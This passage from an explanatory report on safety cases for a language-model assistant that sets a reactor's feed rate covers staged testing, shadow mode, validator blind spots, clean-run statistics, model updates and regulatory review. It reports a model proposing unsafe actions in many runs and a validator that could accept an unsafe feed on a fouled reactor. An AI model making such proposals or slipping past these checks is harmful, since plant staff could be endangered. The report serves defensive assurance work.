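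| The write limits hold whatever the model writes | Tests of every limit on the plant's type of controller | Limits that run on the assistant's own server |
| Every feed the limits allow is safe | A heat balance for the worst plausible fouling | Conditions worse than the calculation assumed |
| The twin is accurate from 8 to 10.5 t/h | Measured jacket temperatures before and after real feed changes | Fouling since engineers last fitted the twin |
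| The fallback works | Timed returns to 10 t/h from every permitted feed | A fault that also disables the fallback |
| The company controls changes | A fixed model version, repeated tests and a change record | A vendor that updates the model without notice |
| The assistant is worth having | A comparison with operators and a conventional optimiser | A simpler tool that does as well |

The consultancy Adelard wrote the most detailed guidance on such arguments, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Under this guidance, a company can argue that the AI's failures are harmless, that other parts of the system stop them from causing harm, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds.

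On the example reactor, if every feed the write limits allow is safe, the company could argue that the assistant's failures are harmless. If the assistant may raise the feed to 12 t/h, the company would have to argue that the validator, the filter and the trip stop its failures. To argue that the assistant removes more risk than it adds, the company would need evidence that the assistant prevents accidents. In the formaldehyde-plant experiments, AI advice helped least with the hardest fault.

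The strongest argument for executing proposals without approval is that the model's errors would be harmless, because this holds however often the model is wrong. But Adelard points out that a random number generator behind the same bounds would be just as safe, so the company still has to show that the AI beats the alternatives. The bounds also limit the benefit, since with a ceiling of 10.5 t/h the assistant can add at most 5% to present production.

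The model's stated confidence cannot make up for missing evidence. Adelard found little evidence that confidence values match the probability of a correct answer, and advises against relying on them in operation.

### Six stages of testing

CISA and its partners advise owners to begin on equipment built for testing, where simple simulations allow quick repetition, then move to realistic non-production systems, and only then to production. The second step includes hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects a real controller to a simulated plant. The table extends this order to six stages for the example reactor. Its numbers are illustrative, and another plant would choose its own.

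| Stage | Entry | Exit | What sends the plant back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past events | Hazard list agreed, model version and prompt fixed | Ten events, 59 attempts each, with no unsafe proposal accepted | An unsafe proposal accepted: redesign the checks and start again |
| Fault injection on the twin | Replay passed, fallback written | 299 clean runs, with the simulated reactor always below 345 K | A run above 345 K: correct the cause and repeat the replay |
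| Hardware in the loop | Documents reviewed by engineers, response times measured | Every limit, time-out and fallback works on a copy of the plant's controller | A wrong tag or unit: return to fault injection |
| Shadow mode | Hardware tests passed, read-only link to the plant | Three months with jacket forecasts within 1 K for the operators' own changes | A jacket error above 3 K: refit the twin and repeat fault injection |
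| Advisory use | Operators trained, approval screen tested | Six months, including summer, with measured results close to the forecasts | Repeated forecast errors, or operators who miss most deliberate errors: return to shadow mode |
| Bounded closed-loop use | Change review complete, limits set at 8 to 10.5 t/h | No exit, but a full review every six months | A jacket error above 3 K, three rejections in a row or any demand on the trip: return to advisory use |

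The fouled reactor would stay in shadow mode because its jacket is 5.7 K colder than the digital twin predicts. Someone would have to clean the jacket or refit the twin before the reactor could leave shadow mode.

In a replay test, engineers give the assistant the readings from a past upset and examine its proposal. One attempt is not enough because a hosted language model often returns different outputs for the same input, although Adelard assumes that an AI component does not. A model that makes a bad proposal in 5% of attempts at a given event has a 95% chance of making at least one in 59 attempts.

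A replay also stops being valid once the assistant proposes something the operators did not do. If it proposes a feed cut in the third minute and the operators waited until the tenth, the rest of the recording does not show how the plant would have responded to the earlier cut. Engineers can judge the first proposal from the record, but they need a simulation to judge later ones.

In fault injection, engineers create faults on purpose. Vyas and colleagues have released a simulated reactor in which engineers can switch on faults such as fouling. Each run records the fault, the proposal, whether the validator accepted it, and the resulting temperatures. In the team's own tests, the same simulation served as both the plant and the validator's model. A stricter test covers the case where the validator's model is wrong by using two simulations, with a heat-transfer figure $UA$ of 42 kW/K in the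 one that represents the reactor and 50 kW/K in the one the validator uses.

The hardware-in-the-loop stage finds errors in the connections. For example, a software simulation may never show that the assistant writes tonnes while the controller expects cubic metres. Engineers can also unplug the assistant's server and time how long the controller takes to return the feed to 10 t/h. CISA and its partners say that virtual controllers can speed up tests that do not depend on physical effects.

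In bounded closed-loop use, only routine feed changes between 8 and 10.5 t/h would go ahead without approval. Operators would keep control of everything else, including faults. Xia lists the need for human intervention in safety-critical conditions as a limitation of the Stuttgart systems.

ONR's advice on phasing is relevant before the final stage. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) suggests strict controls at first, with some relaxation once experience shows that a control is unnecessarily onerous. For the example reactor, a new measurement of $UA$ would be a better reason than experience to raise the feed limit, since six good months at 10.5 t/h reveal little about operation at 12 t/h.

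### What shadow mode and acceptance rates measure

In shadow mode the assistant works on live data, but nobody carries out its proposals. This protects the plant, but it also means that plant data never show what the proposals would have done. For example, the assistant might propose 12 t/h while the operator stays at 10. Only the twin can score the proposal, and a twin that assumes a clean jacket scores it as safe. If the real jacket was fouled, the reactor could have reached 350 K in about 15 minutes. After three months, the record could contain dozens of proposals scored as safe that would have overheated the reactor.

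Shadow mode does show whether answers arrive in time, whether tags and units are right, and how many proposals the write limits would have blocked. Engineers can also use it to test the twin by comparing forecast and measured jacket temperatures each time an operator changes the feed. But operators mostly make changes they already trust, so these comparisons cover the familiar part of the operating range.

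In shadow mode, agreement between the assistant and the operators is limited evidence that the assistant's proposals can be executed without approval. When they agree, plant data show the outcome, but the operator would have made that change anyway. When they disagree, one of them may have been wrong, but shadow mode cannot settle which because the assistant's proposal is not carried out. Engineers can review those cases individually. At ten proposals a day, one disagreement in five would mean two reviews a day.

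Advisory use produces real outcomes, but the share of proposals that operators accept mainly measures their trust in the assistant. Suppose 2% of an assistant's proposals are bad, and operators accept 43% of the bad ones, as the students did, and all the good ones. The acceptance rate is 98.9%, and nearly one executed change in 100 is bad. If instead 1.1% of the proposals are bad and operators refuse only those, the acceptance rate is the same, but none of the executed changes are bad. Comparing each forecast with the temperatures measured afterwards gives better evidence than counting approvals.

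### Faults that nobody put on the list

Tests can cover only the faults that someone thought of. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* describes a validator that caught all 43 deliberately flawed proposals it was given. In 50 runs of a language model, which proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, the validator also caught every invalid proposal in the two categories it covered: mismatches with the plant's piping diagram and actions on a list of forbidden ones. A proposal to set the feed to 12 t/h on a fouled reactor would probably fall outside both categories, because it names a real controller and breaks no listed rule.

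Combinations of faults are easy to overlook. Suppose engineers set the feed to 10.5 t/h and test the earlier 302 K jacket rule, which returns the feed to 10 t/h, against two faults.

| Condition | Jacket needed at 10.5 t/h (K) | Coldest the jacket can get (K) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $UA$ of 40 kW/K | 300.6 | 300 | The jacket falls below 302 K, and the feed returns to 10 t/h |
| Warm cooling water | 308.5 | 302 | Normal operation |
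| Both together | 300.6 | 302 | The jacket stops at 302 K, and the fallback never starts |

Each fault passes the test on its own, but together they leave the cooling 55 kW short. Under the same assumptions as before, the reactor then reaches 350 K in just over 20 minutes. A rule based on the coolant valve, such as returning to 10 t/h when the valve is more than 90% open, would catch all these shortages of cooling. But someone has to think of testing the combination, and 20 single faults can be paired in 190 ways.

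Engineers can also infer less from an AI model's test results than from those of ordinary software. If a conventional program handles 10 t/h and 11 t/h correctly, and engineers can see that it uses the same formula for both, they can infer what it does at 10.5 t/h. Adelard warns that this inference may fail for AI components, which can go wrong far from any expected boundary. To widen the tests, a company can ask operators and an outside engineer to write cases that the developers never see.

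### How many clean runs are enough

If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate that the result still allows, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Ten test runs without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of 26%, because a system that fails 26% of the time would still pass ten tests in a row about one time in 20. The last column of the table shows the effect of each failure rate at ten proposals a day.

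| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still allowed | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 950 |
| 60 | 4.9% | About 180 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 36 |
| 1,825 (six months of closed-loop use) | 0.16% | 6 |
| 1.09 million (300 years) | 1 in 365,000 | 0.01 |

Published results on fault recovery reach the second row at best, with 60 successes in 60 runs. The last row is the target from the earlier risk calculation, one demand on the safety system in 100 years. Showing that a system meets this target would take a 300-year trial, which is impossible.

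It is not practical to demonstrate by testing even the IEC 61511 limit for an ordinary control system, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The company would need to run one reactor for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. Ten identical reactors would cut this to 3.4 years, but ten reactors rarely foul at the same rate or have equally good sensors. A simulation can run many times faster than the plant, but the hours it adds are evidence only about the simulated reactor.

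The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations in which the assistant will be used. Repeating one situation 299 times shows only how much the model's output varies in that situation. Spreading 300 runs over 20 faults gives 15 runs for each, so the failure rate on any particular fault could still be as high as 18%.

If engineers reword the prompt after a failure and start counting again, they give an imperfect system another chance to pass. If they try ten versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one gets through 299 runs without a failure is 40%. They can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance and counting every version they try. If they allow one failure, they need 473 runs to show a failure rate below 1%.

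Testing can show that the write limits work because they are ordinary code with few enough cases to try them all. For feeds from 0 to 20 t/h in steps of 0.1, there are about 40,000 pairs of present and requested feed, and software can check the range and step limits on every pair within minutes. Measurements can show that the twin is accurate at the feeds where engineers tried it, and timed trials can show that the fallback works from each of those feeds. A few hundred runs can show that the assistant is useful.

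Testing cannot show that a language model almost never makes a dangerous proposal, or that the hazard list is complete. The safety case therefore has to assume that the model will at some point propose the worst value it can write, and rely on limits outside the model, including the 10.5 t/h ceiling, the fallback and the separate trip. Adelard recommends considering physical bounds, which could include a mechanical stop that keeps the feed valve from opening too far. The ceiling needs lowering after the test with two faults, because the reactor can support only 10.1 t/h with warm water and a $UA$ of 40 kW/K.

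### What a model update does to the evidence

Test results apply only to the version that engineers tested. Adelard explains that changing a model's training data, design or training process alters its behaviour in ways nobody can feasibly predict. Engineers should expect an update to introduce new errors as well as remove old ones. The count of clean runs therefore restarts at zero with each new version, even if that version scores better on average. No plant could collect 34 years of evidence on one version, because no language model is likely to stay in service that long.

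Adelard expects almost any change to the training process to require complete revalidation of the trained model. ONR writes that not every change does, and recommends an impact assessment to decide how much to repeat. The two positions are compatible if the plant separates the model from the rest of the system. A new model version would go back to the replay stage. A new $UA$ in the twin would need a fresh comparison with the jacket temperature and a repeat of the fault tests, but no new work on the controller connections.

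Trial results can also stop applying to a model that has not changed. Its performance depends on the mix of inputs it receives, and a worn sensor, a hot summer or a new feed supplier can make that mix different from the one in the trial.

Vyas and colleagues propose three practices to keep the model's behaviour reproducible. The plant fixes the model's exact identifier and records it with every decision. After each update, engineers replay a set of recorded faults. They also keep the output format constant, because an update is more likely to break the format than the reasoning, and software detects a broken format immediately.

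In their scheme, the new version passes the replay if the validator accepts its proposals, even if the wording has changed. Ignoring changes in wording is sensible, but relying on the validator carries over its mistakes. For example, a twin with a $UA$ of 50 kW/K accepts 12 t/h from both the old and new versions. Engineers should therefore store a correct answer with each recorded fault, worked out without the twin. They should also hide some faults from whoever adjusts the prompt, or the prompt will gradually be tuned to the whole set.

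A plant can stay on a fixed version of a hosted model only while the vendor offers it. Shadow mode and advisory use take nine months in the example, so if the vendor withdraws the model after a year, the plant gets about three months of closed-loop use before it has to start again with a new version. Running the model on site avoids this deadline. A company can also design the safety case to depend on the write limits, so that it has to repeat only the tests of usefulness and of the connections for each new version.

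Decision logs hold the evidence together. CISA and its partners recommend recording timestamps, inputs and outputs. For the example reactor, a useful entry would contain these items:

- the model identifier, the prompt and the retrieved documents
- the proposal, and every earlier attempt that the validator rejected
- the twin's version, its $UA$ and its forecast
- the verdict, the operator's decision if there was one, and the value written
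- the reactor temperature, jacket temperature and valve position an hour later

If engineers discover in June that the real $UA$ has been 42 kW/K since March, they can use these entries to find every change since March that needed more than 1,680 kW of cooling. They could not tell which approvals relied on the wrong figure if the log omitted the twin's $UA$.

### Who would judge the safety case

No published safety case seems to exist for a language model that writes setpoints in a process plant. The closest work comes from nuclear regulators and mostly concerns narrower AI. In a 2023 pilot, Adelard wrote mock safety, security and environmental cases for AI systems. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) recommends phasing in AI systems to build confidence and experience.

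ONR's 2026 project examined software that screens X-ray images of welds and software that helps sort radioactive waste. Both use models trained on labelled images for a single task. The regulators found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing rules. This finding gives limited support for using a language model in a plant, because a person can check a suspected crack in an image far more easily than a proposed feed rate.

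Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international exercise that used a mock case of AI monitoring a nuclear plant in real time. The participants concluded that an AI system's ability to explain itself is not enough for uses with high safety implications, and that several layers of defence remain essential, according to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. The AI monitored the plant, which is less demanding than changing its settings.

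In its summary of the research, ONR reports that researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure the safety of AI whose failure would have significant consequences. ONR also sees signs that a design with suitable safeguards around the AI may make it possible to demonstrate safety adequately in some applications.

At a British nuclear site, a regulatory team independent of the staff who took part in the trials would assess any real application. An ordinary chemical plant usually has no regulator that approves such software in advance, so the decision would rest mainly with the company's own change review. The people who built the assistant should not decide whether it is ready. ONR expects a mixture of self-assessment, independent internal oversight, external assessment and peer review. For the reactor, the reviewers would need to include a process engineer who can redo the heat balance,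 someone who understands how language models fail, and a control room operator.

ONR notes that specialist AI knowledge is still scarce in the nuclear industry, and a single chemical plant may have none. The operating company can buy that expertise but remains legally accountable. Suppliers may also withhold training data or test results as intellectual property. If a supplier will not commit to announcing changes to its model, the company cannot support a claim that it controls those changes, however well the assistant performed in the trial.
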